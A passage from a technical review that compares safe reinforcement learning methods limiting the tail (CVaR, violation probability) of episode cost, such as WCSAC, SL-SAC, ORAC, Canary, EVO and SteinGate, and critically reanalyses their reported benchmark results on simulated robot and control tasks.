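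A second re-test covers more tasks but reports only mean cost, not tail cost. In *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026) ran the quantile version of WCSAC, their own method, SL-SAC, and four methods that limit average cost on ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks. The four average-cost methods use SAC or TD3, another training method that reuses old experience, with either the plain multiplier update or the PID rule. The cost budget was 25, both tail methods used α = 0.5, and each method had five seeds and 30 test episodes. Each table cell gives return and mean cost.

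| Task | SAC-Lagrangian | Best average-cost method within budget | WCSAC | SL-SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,707 / 13.7 | 1,823 / 4.6 | 2,846 / 10.6 | 3,104 / 3.6 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,777 / 7.2 | 2,777 / 7.2 | 2,814 / 0.0 | 2,828 / 0.0 |
| Walker2d | 2,582 / 28.2 | 2,873 / 23.6 | 2,705 / 29.1 | 3,004 / 5.1 |
| Hopper | 935 / 18.6 | 935 / 18.6 | 1,040 / 15.4 | 1,293 / 12.5 |
| Swimmer | 14.1 / 26.9 | 21.2 / 15.4 | 18.2 / 16.3 | 13.1 / 2.4 |
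| Humanoid | 5,142 / 0.3 | 5,428 / 0.2 | 2,995 / 7.2 | 5,184 / 0.0 |
| CarCircle1 | 19.6 / 29.3 | 28.4 / 11.3 | 17.0 / 15.8 | 17.7 / 8.9 |
| CarGoal1 | 11.9 / 17.3 | 23.9 / 21.5 | 10.3 / 6.8 | 22.2 / 10.1 |
| PointCircle1 | 71.6 / 29.0 | 69.6 / 4.0 | 36.4 / 10.7 | 46.7 / 19.2 |
| PointGoal1 | 15.0 / 20.0 | 16.4 / 17.4 | 5.5 / 3.2 | 11.0 / 16.9 |

SAC-Lagrangian and WCSAC come closest to differing only in the safety limit, and which one had the higher return depends on the type of task. WCSAC had the higher return on five of the six speed-limit tasks at the top of the table. It had the lower return on all four navigation tasks, by 13% on the two Car tasks, 49% on PointCircle1 and 64% on PointGoal1.

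Much of the reward loss on PointGoal1 came from caution that the tail limit didn't require. CVaR at α = 0.5 is at most twice the mean, so WCSAC's CVaR was at most 6.3, a quarter of the limit. The two re-tests of the quantile critic erred in opposite directions on versions of the same task. In McCarthy and colleagues' runs, the robot exceeded the limit and earned nearly as much reward as SAC-Lagrangian. In Keswani and colleagues' runs, it stayed far below the limit and earned about a third as much as SAC-Lagrangian. This difference suggests that implementation and tuning affect how much reward is lost to tail control at least as much as the limit does.

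### Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic

SL-SAC changes two parts of WCSAC. First, it trains three pairs of reward critics and adds random noise to their updates (Langevin dynamics), which is meant to keep the critics different from one another and stop them settling on poor solutions. Second, it updates the Lagrange multiplier using the CVaR of recent episode costs, whereas WCSAC uses its cost critic's predictions. The penalty therefore rises whenever the worst recent episodes exceed the cost limit, whatever the cost critic predicts. The policy still relies on the cost critic to determine which actions to avoid.

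Keswani and colleagues report that SL-SAC had the lowest cost on seven of the ten tasks, counting a tie with WCSAC on HalfCheetah. This count is a poor measure of how well the method solves the constrained problem, in which there is no benefit to reducing cost further below the budget. On Humanoid, for instance, SL-SAC had the lowest mean cost, at 0.00 against 0.16, but the budget was 25 and its return was lower. It is more useful to compare returns among the methods that met the average budget. SL-SAC had the highest return of these on four tasks (Ant, HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper). On each of the other six, at least one average-cost method met the average budget and had a higher return. On PointCircle1, TD3-Lagrangian had a return of 69.6 at a mean cost of 4.0, while SL-SAC had a return of 46.7 at a mean cost of 19.2. This comparison favours the average-cost methods, because it uses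 the best of four baselines on each task, and a designer would not know beforehand which one that was. SL-SAC's mean cost was within budget on all ten tasks, while each of the four baselines exceeded the budget on at least one.

SL-SAC had a higher return than WCSAC, which has the same tail limit, on nine tasks. Its cost was lower on six tasks, tied on HalfCheetah, and higher on CarGoal1, PointCircle1 and PointGoal1. Better reward critics may account for part of the difference. Keswani and colleagues found that replacing the noisy updates with a standard optimiser lowered return and made cost more variable. SL-SAC remained competitive when it used a single pair of reward critics, so its results do not depend only on having more networks.

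Although SL-SAC limits CVaR, its main results contain no tail measurement. The mean costs do put an upper bound on the tail average. On seven of the ten tasks the mean cost was below 12.5, so the worst half of the pooled test episodes must have averaged within the budget of 25. Hopper's mean was slightly too high for this guarantee, at 12.53. The same guarantee for the worst tenth requires an overall mean of at most 2.5, which only HalfCheetah, Humanoid and Swimmer met. On the other tasks, the worst tenth could have averaged within the budget or far above it.

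The published ± figures don't settle the matter either. Keswani and colleagues describe them as standard errors across seeds, but on Swimmer the figure is 7.00 around a mean of 2.40. If costs cannot be negative, the standard error across seeds cannot exceed the mean, and even the standard deviation across five seeds cannot exceed 5.4. The ± probably describes variation between episodes, in which case the table doesn't show how much the training runs differed.

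Keswani and colleagues also trained SL-SAC with α set to 0.2, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Varying α tests the tail limit better than any comparison between algorithms, because α = 1 turns the same method into an average-cost method. Cost fell as α shrank, and at α = 1 it was often near or above the budget. Returns stayed similar, and they conclude that the extra safety did not reduce performance. But the curves show average cost during training, which a stricter limit should lower whether or not it has any particular effect on the tail.

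Their last test used MetaDrive, a driving simulator with randomly generated roads and traffic, and a budget of 0.1 collisions or departures from the road per episode. SL-SAC and WCSAC did best, and SL-SAC had the lower average cost of the two, but every method stayed above the budget.

### Does a tail limit make exploration too cautious?

The ORAC paper offers an explanation for the lost return. Early in training, the cost critic is inaccurate and may overestimate the cost of a safe route. A policy that penalises the tail of the predicted cost distribution then avoids that route, so it never gathers the experience that would correct the estimate. The robot can end up with a safe policy that does little of the task, even though a better safe policy exists.

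ORAC changes only the actions with which the agent collects experience. At each training step it moves the policy's mean action a limited distance in the direction that most increases

(optimistic reward) − w × (optimistic tail cost).

The optimistic reward is the average of two reward critics' predictions plus a multiple of their disagreement. The optimistic tail cost is the CVaR calculated after subtracting a multiple of the disagreement between cost critics from each predicted quantile. Where the critics disagree, usually because they have seen little data, actions therefore look more rewarding and less costly than the average prediction. The weight w is the Lagrange multiplier minus the unused budget:

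w = max(0, λ − (d − optimistic tail cost)).

If the multiplier is 3, the budget 10 and the optimistic tail cost 8, then w is 1, and reward has more influence on where the agent explores. The shift shrinks to zero over training. ORAC updates the policy, critics and multiplier in the same way as WCSAC, so a difference in their results measures the effect of exploration, not the tail limit.

McCarthy and colleagues first tested the idea in GuardedMaze, a small grid with two paths to a goal. The short path costs 2, or 20 when a guard is present, and the agent cannot see the guard. The long path always costs 4. The budget is 5, and the tail methods used α = 0.05. With a guard in 15% of episodes, the short path has a mean cost of

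0.85 × 2 + 0.15 × 20 = 4.7,

which meets an average limit, but its CVaR is 20. At 10% the mean is 3.8 and the CVaR is still 20. An average-cost agent should therefore take the short path and a tail-limited agent the long one.

SAC-Lagrangian took the short path on all ten seeds at both guard probabilities. WCSAC found the long path on six of ten seeds at 15% and three at 10%, while ORAC found it on all ten at 15% and eight at 10%. Over the two settings, ORAC succeeded in 18 of 20 runs and WCSAC in nine, a gap that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. More optimistic exploration clearly helped in this maze, though McCarthy and colleagues also had to place a small reward in a far corner because early agents did not explore the long path enough.

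The maze experiment does not show that the tail limit caused the poor exploration, because the long path takes more steps and is harder to find, and SAC-Lagrangian never needed it. A fairer control would lower the average budget from 5 to 4 with a guard probability of 15%, so that always taking the short path breaks the average limit too. The tail penalty would be the likely cause of WCSAC's failures if SAC-Lagrangian then found the long path reliably, whereas the maze would be the cause if SAC-Lagrangian also got stuck.

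The benefit is much less certain on the navigation tasks. ORAC's return was higher than WCSAC's in three of the four comparisons in the first table, by 0.4 to 1.1, and lower in the fourth. McCarthy and colleagues call the increase from 10.1 to 11.2 on PointButton1 significant, but the spread around each figure is more than 3. If their ± figures are standard deviations across the ten seeds, no difference between ORAC and WCSAC in return, mean cost or CVaR on these tasks reaches two standard errors.

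Whether ORAC met the limit also depended on its settings. On PointButton1 at α = 0.5, ORAC met the budget of 10 with a CVaR of 9.6, while WCSAC exceeded it with 11.9. McCarthy and colleagues tried seven other ORAC settings there, changing the amount of optimism or the number of cost critics, with four seeds each. Six of them exceeded the limit, with CVaRs from 10.3 to 14.6. However, with eight cost critics at α = 0.25, ORAC had a reward of 12.7 and a CVaR of 8.2, compared with 6.7 and 12.0 for WCSAC. That is the largest advantage in the navigation results, but it comes from one favourable setting among several.

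Changing how WCSAC calculates CVaR made a much larger difference than changing how it explores. The new calculation cut the tail cost on PointButton1 from 25.8 to 13.0. In GuardedMaze, however, WCSAC with the new calculation never found the long path, and McCarthy and colleagues kept the original calculation there.

The third test, CityLearn, simulates a building whose controller must keep the temperature comfortable while using little electricity from the grid. Power cuts occur at random, and a cautious controller charges the battery in advance. Each episode represents a month, the cost budget is 720, and α is 0.05. ORAC had a return of −1,299 and WCSAC −1,418, with almost equal tail costs of 703 and 700. If the ± figures are again standard deviations, the gap in return is nearly three standard errors with ten seeds, which makes it better evidence for ORAC than the robot results.

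Both tail methods, WCSAC and ORAC, had much lower returns than SAC-Lagrangian, which scored −606. But SAC-Lagrangian broke its average limit, with a mean cost of 773 and a CVaR of 861, so its return includes savings that the limit forbids. The tail methods were not much better prepared for power cuts. During outages, the temperature was outside the comfort band 73% of the time with SAC-Lagrangian, 70% with WCSAC and 65% with ORAC, and SAC-Lagrangian left slightly less energy demand unmet than either tail method.

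### Limiting the worst time steps instead of the worst episodes

*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) applies CVaR, which is one of the optimized certainty equivalents, a family of risk measures, to single time steps. In the speed-limit tasks, the average speed over the fastest 30% of steps must stay within the threshold.

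The method is a wrapper around an ordinary training algorithm, here PPO. It replaces the reward r with

r − λ [ν + (1/0.3) max(v − ν, 0) − c],

where v is the current speed, c the threshold, and ν an adjustable number that should settle at the speed exceeded on 30% of steps. For fixed λ and ν this is a normal reward, and PPO can maximise it without any change. The approach has a theoretical advantage too. Lee and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the penalised problem has the same solution as the constrained one, and they note that earlier work on the CVaR of whole episodes had no such result.

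A policy can meet this limit and still have a high episode cost. Suppose HalfCheetah, with a speed threshold of 3.21, runs at 3.0 for 700 steps and alternates between 3.1 and 3.3 for the other 300. Without discounting, its fastest 30% of steps average 3.2, so it meets the limit. But it exceeds the threshold on 150 steps, six times the usual budget of 25. However, the constraint depends on how far the robot exceeds the threshold, while the benchmark only counts the steps on which it does.

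Lee and colleagues trained agents on HalfCheetah, Hopper, Swimmer and Walker2d for up to 18 million steps, adding a little random noise to every action because the simulator is otherwise deterministic. The multiplier and ν stabilized, and ν matched the 30% point of the speed distribution over 100 test episodes. This shows that the algorithm can control its chosen quantity once its step sizes are tuned. It is unknown whether an average limit would have done worse, because the only baseline was unconstrained PPO and they do not give a number of seeds.

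They also tested the Point robot on four navigation tasks, where v is 1 during a violation and 0 otherwise, with a limit of zero. Cost averaged exactly zero over the last ten evaluation episodes on every task. Return fell from 24.3 to 2.6 on Button, from 60.2 to 39.2 on Circle and from 21.9 to 13.6 on Goal, but rose from 0.9 to 2.4 on Push.

These results do not test the tail criterion. A cost that is never negative has a CVaR of zero only if its average is zero, so limiting either to zero imposes the same constraint. The tests were also easier than usual in one respect, because every episode started the robot from the same state. Lee and colleagues compare their zero costs with published results for other PPO-based methods, but those results come from Ji and colleagues' standard tasks, which do not fix the starting state.

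### Earlier trust-region methods and CPPO

Before these studies, Kim and Oh had brought CVaR into trust-region methods, which include CPO. Their 2022 paper, *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk*, introduced OffTRC, which limits CVaR at each update and reuses old experience. To keep that experience informative, OffTRC restricts how far the policy can move from the data in the replay buffer. Kim and Oh reported that it met its constraints early in training and still earned high returns.

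Kim, Lee and Oh followed with SDAC in *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints* (2023). SDAC limits the mean cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation. McCarthy and colleagues object that this reduces uncertainty about cost in general, not specifically the risk of high costs. On the car-button task, SDAC with a stricter α had fewer violations and more reward than the competing methods. A stricter limit cannot raise the best attainable return, so the extra reward must come from better training, and the comparison doesn't show that a stricter limit sacrifices no reward. The paper's main measure of safety, a count of violations, also leaves out how severe the worst episodes were.

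Another method with a similar name, CPPO, applies CVaR to the return, so that the worst episodes must still earn enough reward, and has no separate safety cost. In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk*, Ying, Zhou and colleagues (2022) tested the policies on simulated robots with disturbed observations and altered physics, and found that CPPO kept more of its return than standard methods did. These tests measured robustness to changed conditions, not whether a policy stays within a cost budget. The two aims may conflict in a task with a speed limit, because a robot can raise its worst returns by running faster.

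### The studies side by side

The table covers the studies that compare a tail method with some other kind of method, and leaves out comparisons between two tail methods.

| Study | What the tail limit applies to | Compared with | Tail of episode cost measured? | Return of the tail methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCarthy and colleagues, navigation | episode cost, α = 0.5 and 0.25 | SAC-Lagrangian, over its average limit | yes | 3% to 31% lower |
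| McCarthy and colleagues, CityLearn | episode cost, α = 0.05 | SAC-Lagrangian, over its average limit | yes | much lower |
| Keswani and colleagues, SL-SAC | episode cost, α = 0.5 | best of four average-cost methods within budget | no, mean only | higher on 4 tasks, lower on 6 |
| Lee and colleagues | single steps, α = 0.3 | PPO without a limit | no | lower on 3 navigation tasks, higher on 1 |
| Kim, Lee and Oh, SDAC | mean cost plus a multiple of its spread | other safe methods | no, violation counts | higher on car-button |
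| Ying and colleagues, CPPO | return | standard methods | no safety cost | higher |

The studies in which tail control did not lower return either used running tasks or compared different algorithms. Within a single method, tightening α from 0.5 to 0.25 lowered return on both of McCarthy and colleagues' navigation tasks, for both WCSAC and ORAC. SL-SAC maintained its return as α shrank, but its tail was not measured, so it is unclear how much protection the smaller α added.

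Only McCarthy and colleagues measured the tail of episode cost against an average-cost baseline, and in their results the mean fell about as much as the tail. WCSAC at α = 0.5 had a mean cost 68% lower than SAC-Lagrangian's on PointGoal1 and 66% lower on PointButton1. Its average cost over the worst quarter of episodes was 62% and 54% lower. In CityLearn, WCSAC's tail cost was 162 below SAC-Lagrangian's and its mean cost was 149 below. The tail-limited policies therefore had safer worst episodes mainly because cost fell across episodes generally.

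## What happens when the limit is on the probability of a violation or on every episode?

A CVaR method has to estimate how much the worst episodes cost, while a limit on the probability of a violation, P(C > d) ≤ ε, requires only a count of the episodes that go over budget. The probability limit can still be harder to train with, because each episode shows only whether it went over budget, and under a strict limit very few do.

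### Why rare violations are hard to learn from

If ε is 0.02 and the current policy goes over budget in exactly 2% of episodes, a batch of 100 episodes contains two violations on average, with a standard deviation of 1.4, and 13% of batches contain none. Estimating a violation rate of 0.1% with the same relative precision takes about 2,000 episodes per update.

The yes-or-no signal also leaves out near misses. With a budget of 25, episodes with costs of 0 and 24 count the same, so a batch without violations doesn't show which actions brought the robot close to the limit.

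Tangri and Calliess calculate how quickly the noise grows as ε shrinks. They divide the variance of each estimate by the square of the quantity it estimates, and find that under certain assumptions this ratio is inversely proportional to the number of informative episodes. In a batch of N episodes, about pN are informative for a count of violations, where p is the violation probability. For a CVaR estimate, the informative episodes are the worst εN. For an estimate built from the mean and variance of cost, they are the fN episodes with any cost, where f is the share of such episodes. If most episodes incur some cost, only this last estimate keeps its precision as ε approaches zero. Over 30 training runs on a small grid task, the relative noise of the first two estimates rose as ε fell while that of the third stayed flat, which fits the theory.

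### From Cantelli's inequality to a training constraint

Their method, Canary, therefore controls the violation probability through the mean μ and standard deviation σ of episode cost. Cantelli's inequality holds for any distribution with a finite variance. It limits the probability of landing at least a distance x above the mean:

P(C − μ ≥ x) ≤ σ² / (σ² + x²).

For a policy whose mean is below the budget, set x = d − μ, so that the left side becomes the probability of reaching the budget. The violation probability cannot exceed ε if the right side is at most ε:

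σ² / (σ² + (d − μ)²) ≤ ε.

Multiplying out and collecting the terms in σ² gives Canary's constraint:

(1/ε − 1) σ² ≤ (d − μ)².

With ε = 0.1, a budget of 25 and a mean of 10, this requires 9σ² ≤ 225, so the standard deviation can be at most 5. At ε = 0.02, the factor rises from 9 to 49, and the standard deviation can be at most about 2.1.

Taking square roots turns the constraint into μ + σ√((1 − ε)/ε) ≤ d. The left side is the highest CVaR that any distribution with this mean and standard deviation can have, as the discussion of WCSAC's Gaussian formula noted. A policy that satisfies Canary's constraint therefore meets both the limit on the probability of a violation and the CVaR limit at the same level.

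This protection against every possible distribution excludes many safe policies. A policy with a cost of 0 in half its episodes and 20 in the other half never exceeds the budget of 25. The constraint still excludes it, because its standard deviation is 10, twice what the constraint allows for its mean of 10.

To train on the variance, Canary needs the average of C², which is not a sum of separate step costs. Tangri and Calliess rewrite it as one by tracking the cost so far in the episode, y. Without discounting,

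C² = Σ (cₜ² + 2 yₜ cₜ).

A violation with a cost of 1 adds 1 to the total if it is the first in the episode and 41 if it comes after 20 others. The robot needs the accumulated cost y to act on this difference, so Canary adds it to the robot's observations.

Canary's update extends CPO. If some nearby policy is predicted to satisfy both the mean limit and the Cantelli constraint, Canary picks the one with the highest predicted return. If nearby policies are predicted to satisfy only the mean limit, it moves towards satisfying the Cantelli constraint and ignores reward. If they are predicted to satisfy neither, it lowers the mean cost.

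The stability result does not cover the distributions that matter most. Suppose a policy has a cost of 5 in 99% of episodes and 1,000 in the rest. Every episode has some cost, so f is 1, but the rare episodes produce nearly all the variance. About 74% of 30-episode batches contain only costs of 5. In those batches the estimated variance is zero and the constraint appears to hold, although the true standard deviation is 99. Tangri and Calliess exclude such cases by assuming that no small share of episodes dominates the estimate.

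### Canary's results

Tangri and Calliess tested Canary on three tasks with ε = 0.02. In EcoAnt, a four-legged agent runs, and the cost is the energy it uses, with a budget of 150. PointGoal is a rebuilt version of PointGoal1 with a budget of 100 instead of the usual 25. IcyLake is a four-by-four grid where each visit to an icy tile costs 1 and the budget is 5.5.

Each cell gives the average violation probability, the share of 30 runs within the 2% limit, and the return, all measured over the second half of training. Two of the competing methods, CVaR-CPO and a version of CPPO, limit CVaR. CVaR-CPO adds a distributional cost critic to CPO.

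| Method | EcoAnt | PointGoal | IcyLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 69.4% / 0% / 1,321 | 51.2% / 0% / 69.0 | 30.8% / 0% / 1.00 |
| CPO on a count of violations | 3.0% / 0% / 203 | 6.0% / 0% / 12.1 | 4.1% / 7% / 0.96 |
| CPPO | 4.8% / 3% / 48 | 4.5% / 47% / 7.3 | 35.4% / 0% / 1.00 |
| CVaR-CPO | 3.8% / 0% / 123 | 1.5% / 87% / 6.4 | 2.0% / 53% / 0.93 |
| Canary | 0.2% / 100% / 81 | 1.1% / 87% / 4.0 | 1.6% / 87% / 0.67 |

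Canary had the lowest violation probability on every task. Tangri and Calliess call it the only method that reliably met the limit on all of them, although CVaR-CPO was equally reliable on PointGoal. None of the other methods limits average cost, and the version of CPO tested here constrains the probability of a violation. The results therefore compare ways of enforcing a rare-violation limit and don't show how a limit on average cost would have performed.

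On the two robot tasks, EcoAnt and PointGoal, Canary's return was only about 6% of PPO's. Even CPO, the least constrained competing method, reached only 15% on EcoAnt and 18% on PointGoal. On IcyLake, CVaR-CPO's average violation probability was right at the limit, and its return was 93% of PPO's, compared with 67% for Canary.

The CVaR methods failed because they enforced their limit poorly, not because the criterion is weak. Since a CVaR limit implies the VaR limit at the same level, a run with a violation rate of 3.8% must have exceeded its CVaR limit. Poor tuning doesn't explain CPPO's failure on IcyLake either. Tangri and Calliess tried 12 settings there, and all of them ended with violation rates between 32% and 37%. Raising the multiplier to its maximum made no difference.

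Canary often failed to meet its own constraint too. At ε = 0.02, the constraint requires the mean cost to be at least seven standard deviations below the budget. The median distance was 6.1 standard deviations on EcoAnt and 5.0 on PointGoal, and no run on either task satisfied the constraint. At those distances, Cantelli's inequality guarantees only violation rates below 2.6% and 3.8%. The measured rates were lower because the actual cost distributions were less extreme than the worst case the inequality allows.

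Some of Canary's advantage could therefore come from having a stricter target than the other methods. In a separate test on IcyLake with different values of ε, Canary's violation rates settled at a quarter to a half of the permitted level. All 30 CPO runs on EcoAnt ended above 2%, averaging 3.0% with very little spread, so a lower ε might have brought them within the limit at a higher return than Canary's 81. Tangri and Calliess did not test this.

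The same measurements are strong evidence that episode cost does not follow a bell curve. Under a bell curve, the violation probability would be roughly one in a billion on EcoAnt and one in ten million on PointGoal. The actual rate was about two million times higher on EcoAnt and thirty thousand times higher on PointGoal.

If the mean cost is at least three standard deviations below the budget, the CVaR at α = 0.1 is within budget for any cost distribution. The median Canary run on both robot tasks met this condition, though it did very little of the task.

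### Fitting the extreme tail

Another response to scarce data is to assume a shape for the tail and fit it to the high costs that did occur. Extreme value theory supplies the shape. For a wide class of distributions, the amount by which a quantity exceeds a high threshold approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution,

P(excess > x) = (1 + ξx/s)^(−1/ξ),

where s sets the scale and ξ sets how heavy the tail is. *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, a 2024 paper, estimates CVaR this way. In simulations that included hedging financial options, the method could beat estimates based on the raw sample, which did poorly when tail observations were scarce. But it works only for policies with few adjustable parameters, which excludes the neural networks in robot experiments.

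Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply the idea to neural networks with a method called EVO. It takes the mean episode cost as the threshold, fits the Pareto distribution to the episodes above it, and calculates a margin that brings the threshold up to a chosen high quantile. The constraint is then

mean cost + margin ≤ d.

Suppose the mean is 10, 40 of 100 episodes exceed it, and the designer allows 5% of episodes over budget. The margin added to the mean must then cover all but 5 of those 40 episodes. With s = 5 and ξ close to zero, the margin is 10.4, so the estimated quantile is 20.4 and the policy passes at a budget of 25. With the same scale and ξ = 0.5, the margin is 18.3, so the estimated quantile rises to 28.3 and the policy fails. Whether the policy passes therefore depends on ξ, which is hard to estimate from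 40 episodes.

EVO uses CPO's update but adds the margin to the predicted mean cost. Each update therefore works like an average-cost update with a lower budget, 14.6 in the first case and 6.7 in the second. The fitted tail determines how much lower the budget is, but the policy step lowers the mean cost.

EVO adds two measures to deal with scarce data. It replays experiences with extreme rewards or costs more often, and it adds old episodes to the fit after multiplying their costs by the ratio of the new policy's action probabilities to the old policy's. The second step is questionable because multiplying an episode's cost by this ratio gives the same average as multiplying its weight, but a different tail. For example, an ordinary cost of 20 with a ratio of 3 becomes an extreme cost of 60 that never occurred. The choice of threshold is another weakness, since EVO uses the mean, while the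 theorem behind the Pareto shape concerns very high thresholds.

Gao and colleagues prove that EVO has a lower probability of violation than methods that limit expected cost. They also report that it had far fewer violations during training while achieving competitive returns. A later retest also found a low violation rate, but the returns were not competitive on every task.

### Putting the budget in the robot's observations

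*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) aims for the strictest limit, keeping the cost within budget in every episode. The method adds the state of the safety constraint, in effect the remaining budget, to the robot's observations. It also changes the objective so that the robot no longer gains by exceeding the budget. No separate constraint remains, so any standard training algorithm can solve the new problem. One policy can also serve several budgets, because the starting budget is another observation.

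The gauge lets the robot keep the running count that an every-episode limit often requires, but the robot has to learn from experience which actions will use up the budget. If it misjudges a hazard, it can still exceed the budget.

Reachability methods such as RESPO aim for no violations. They estimate the set of states from which the agent can still avoid every future violation, and maximise reward within that set. If the agent is outside the set, they try to return it while violating the constraint as little as possible. This suits a robot that must never hit a wall, but the usual benchmarks set a budget that permits some violations.

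### SteinGate

*SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compares the whole distribution of recent episode costs, without fitting the tail, to a reference distribution that the designer considers safe. The result determines what the next update should do.

The method first divides each episode's cost by the budget and caps the result at 1. With a budget of 25, a cost of 10 becomes 0.4, while costs of 26 and 400 both become 1. The reference distribution has an acceptable share of episodes at exactly 0, an acceptable share at 1, and a smooth curve for the costs in between. The default curve is a Beta(2, 5) distribution with a mean of 0.29, which is a cost of about 7 when the budget is 25.

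The algorithm then calculates

U = risk of the reference + λ × (discrepancy between recent costs and the reference).

The discrepancy has three parts. The first two are the shortfall in zero-cost episodes and the excess of over-budget episodes. The third is a kernelized Stein discrepancy, which compares the sampled costs between zero and the budget with the slope of the reference curve's logarithm, so it needs no estimate of the policy's own cost distribution. The next update is used to increase reward if U is at most 0.10, and only to reduce cost otherwise. Because no update combines reward and cost, a high reward cannot outweigh a violation, as it can when a Lagrange multiplier is too low.

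Chemingui and colleagues prove that U is an upper bound on the policy's risk if λ, the weight on the Stein discrepancy, is large enough and at least 1. They set λ to 0.10 in their experiments, so the guarantee doesn't apply there.

The settings also make it unclear what the reference contributes. They include the values 0.5 and 0.02 for the function that converts costs to risk. If these are the midpoint and width of a smooth step, the default reference has a risk of about 0.11, and U exceeds 0.10 before the method adds any discrepancy. The test could then pass only through a built-in exception, which substitutes the measured risk when almost no episode is over budget and that risk is no higher than the reference's. The robot would therefore pursue reward only after a batch with almost no violations in which at most about a tenth of episodes used more than half the budget. This rule might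 work well, but it could be applied without computing a Stein discrepancy.

### SteinGate's results

Chemingui and colleagues trained each method for ten million steps on six seeds, with a budget of 25. CPO was the average-cost baseline, and SteinGate also used it for its updates. They also compared SteinGate with EVO, Sauté RL and Simmer, a relative of Sauté RL that changes the safety budget in stages during training. Each cell gives the share of episodes over budget in the last fifth of training and the average return of the episodes within budget.

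| Method | PointGoal1 | CarGoal1 | PointCircle1 | CarCircle1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO (average limit) | 74.2% / 19.2 | 74.3% / 22.9 | 22.5% / 47.2 | 42.2% / 18.2 |
| Sauté RL | 43.7% / 14.3 | 42.5% / 17.5 | 0.8% / 41.3 | 0.2% / 14.3 |
| Simmer | 14.2% / 12.3 | 30.2% / 15.6 | 8.5% / 40.8 | 2.3% / 14.5 |
| EVO | 1.2% / 3.7 | 0.3% / 3.2 | 1.0% / 44.3 | 0.5% / 15.6 |
| SteinGate | 1.3% / 9.8 | 0.2% / 12.7 | 0.8% / 46.2 | 0.3% / 16.8 |

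SteinGate and EVO both kept violations to about 1% or less on all four tasks, and SteinGate had the higher return on each. On the Goal tasks, its return was 2.7 and 3.9 times EVO's. Some of this gap may come from how Chemingui and colleagues set up EVO. Nine settings were undocumented in EVO's released code, and they chose the values after a limited search.

Sauté RL is designed to keep every episode within budget, but more than 40% of its episodes on the Goal tasks exceeded it. Chemingui and colleagues write that SteinGate consistently earned more reward within budget than Sauté RL and Simmer. Their table shows this only for the Circle tasks. On the Goal tasks, Sauté RL and Simmer both earned more reward than SteinGate, but with far more violations.

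The violation rates are more precise than those from a typical test of 100 episodes because they cover the last fifth of training, which contains about 2,000 episodes per seed on the Goal tasks. However, they average over many successive policies that were still exploring.

Like several earlier comparisons, the one with CPO does not test an average-cost method that reliably meets its limit. Chemingui and colleagues describe CPO's mean cost as close to or above the limit for long periods. The return figures also favour methods with many violations, because they include only episodes that stayed within budget. CPO's 19.2 on PointGoal1 comes from a quarter of its episodes, which may have had the easiest layouts.

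For four running tasks, Chemingui and colleagues publish only curves of return and mean cost. In these curves, SteinGate quickly reached costs within the limit, while CPO's cost oscillated, most on Ant and HalfCheetah. On CarGoal1, SteinGate also stayed safe with eight episodes per update instead of the usual 16, though its results varied more.

### What clipping loses

*SteinGate* claims in its abstract to reduce both the frequency and the severity of violations. The experiments measure frequency, but the only evidence on severity is the mean cost during training, which combines the two.

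The frequency of violations only loosely bounds the tail of the cost distribution. On PointGoal1, 1.3% of SteinGate's episodes went over budget. If each of those episodes had a cost of 26 and the rest had none, CVaR at α = 0.1 would be 3.4. If each had the maximum cost of 1,000 and the rest were just within budget, CVaR would be about 152. The published results are compatible with any value in between, so they don't show whether SteinGate's policies were tail-safe.

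The next table applies the criteria to three hypothetical policies, with d = 25 and α = ε = 0.1. The fourth column gives the standard deviation and, in brackets, the highest value that Canary's constraint permits.

| Costs of 100 episodes | Mean | Over budget | Standard deviation | CVaR | Limits met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cost 0, 50 cost 20 | 10 | 0% | 10 (5) | 20 | all except Canary's |
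| 95 cost 5, 5 cost 26 | 6.1 | 5% | 4.6 (6.3) | 15.5 | all except every-episode |
| 95 cost 5, 5 cost 400 | 24.8 | 5% | 86 (0.1) | 202.5 | average and VaR only |

After clipping, the second and third policies are identical, so SteinGate's test gives them the same result, as a VaR limit does. The third policy also meets the average limit, so adding that limit to a violation limit would not exclude it. Canary's constraint does exclude it, because a cost of 400 enters the average of C² as 160,000. EVO responds only partly to the size of very high costs. It limits a quantile, which doesn't depend on how far costs exceed it, but very high costs change the fitted shape and so tend to raise the margin.

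Clipping is harmless when going further over the budget makes nothing worse, as when a battery has already run out. It also stops one huge cost from dominating a batch of 16 episodes, which makes the test more stable. In the benchmarks, though, cost counts steps in violation, and spending 400 steps in a hazard is worse than spending 26. SteinGate's recovery updates lower cost and may reduce severity as a side effect, but they begin only after the test fails.

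### The price in return

The loss of return under a strict limit varies more with the task than with the criterion. On the Circle tasks, SteinGate, EVO and Sauté RL all kept violations to 1% or less, with returns 2% to 22% below CPO's. On the Goal tasks, only SteinGate and EVO came close to that violation rate. SteinGate's return was 49% below CPO's on PointGoal1 and 45% below on CarGoal1, and EVO's was more than 80% below on both.

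The difference may depend on whether the danger stays in the same place. In the Circle tasks, the robot follows a fixed path and incurs cost only when it leaves a fixed region, so it can learn where the boundary is and stay just inside it. In the Goal tasks, hazards lie between the robot and its target in a new arrangement every episode. To go over budget only once in a hundred episodes, the robot has to handle even unusual layouts, and a policy that hasn't learned to steer through them can stay within budget only by slowing down or keeping away from the hazards. Canary's return on its own version of PointGoal was also very low, even with a budget four times as high.

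## When can tail cost be brought within budget without losing reward?

The low returns on the Goal tasks leave open whether a better method could control the tail there and still do the task. To investigate this, Tetteh and Fleming measured the tails of five average-cost methods in navigation, tried four kinds of stricter constraint, and then compared navigation with running tasks. They call the tail controllable "at held return" if one of the tested policies is tail-safe and has a return comparable to that of a policy with a heavier tail. They set no numerical tolerance for "comparable" because reward scales differ between tasks, so each comparison needs its own judgement.

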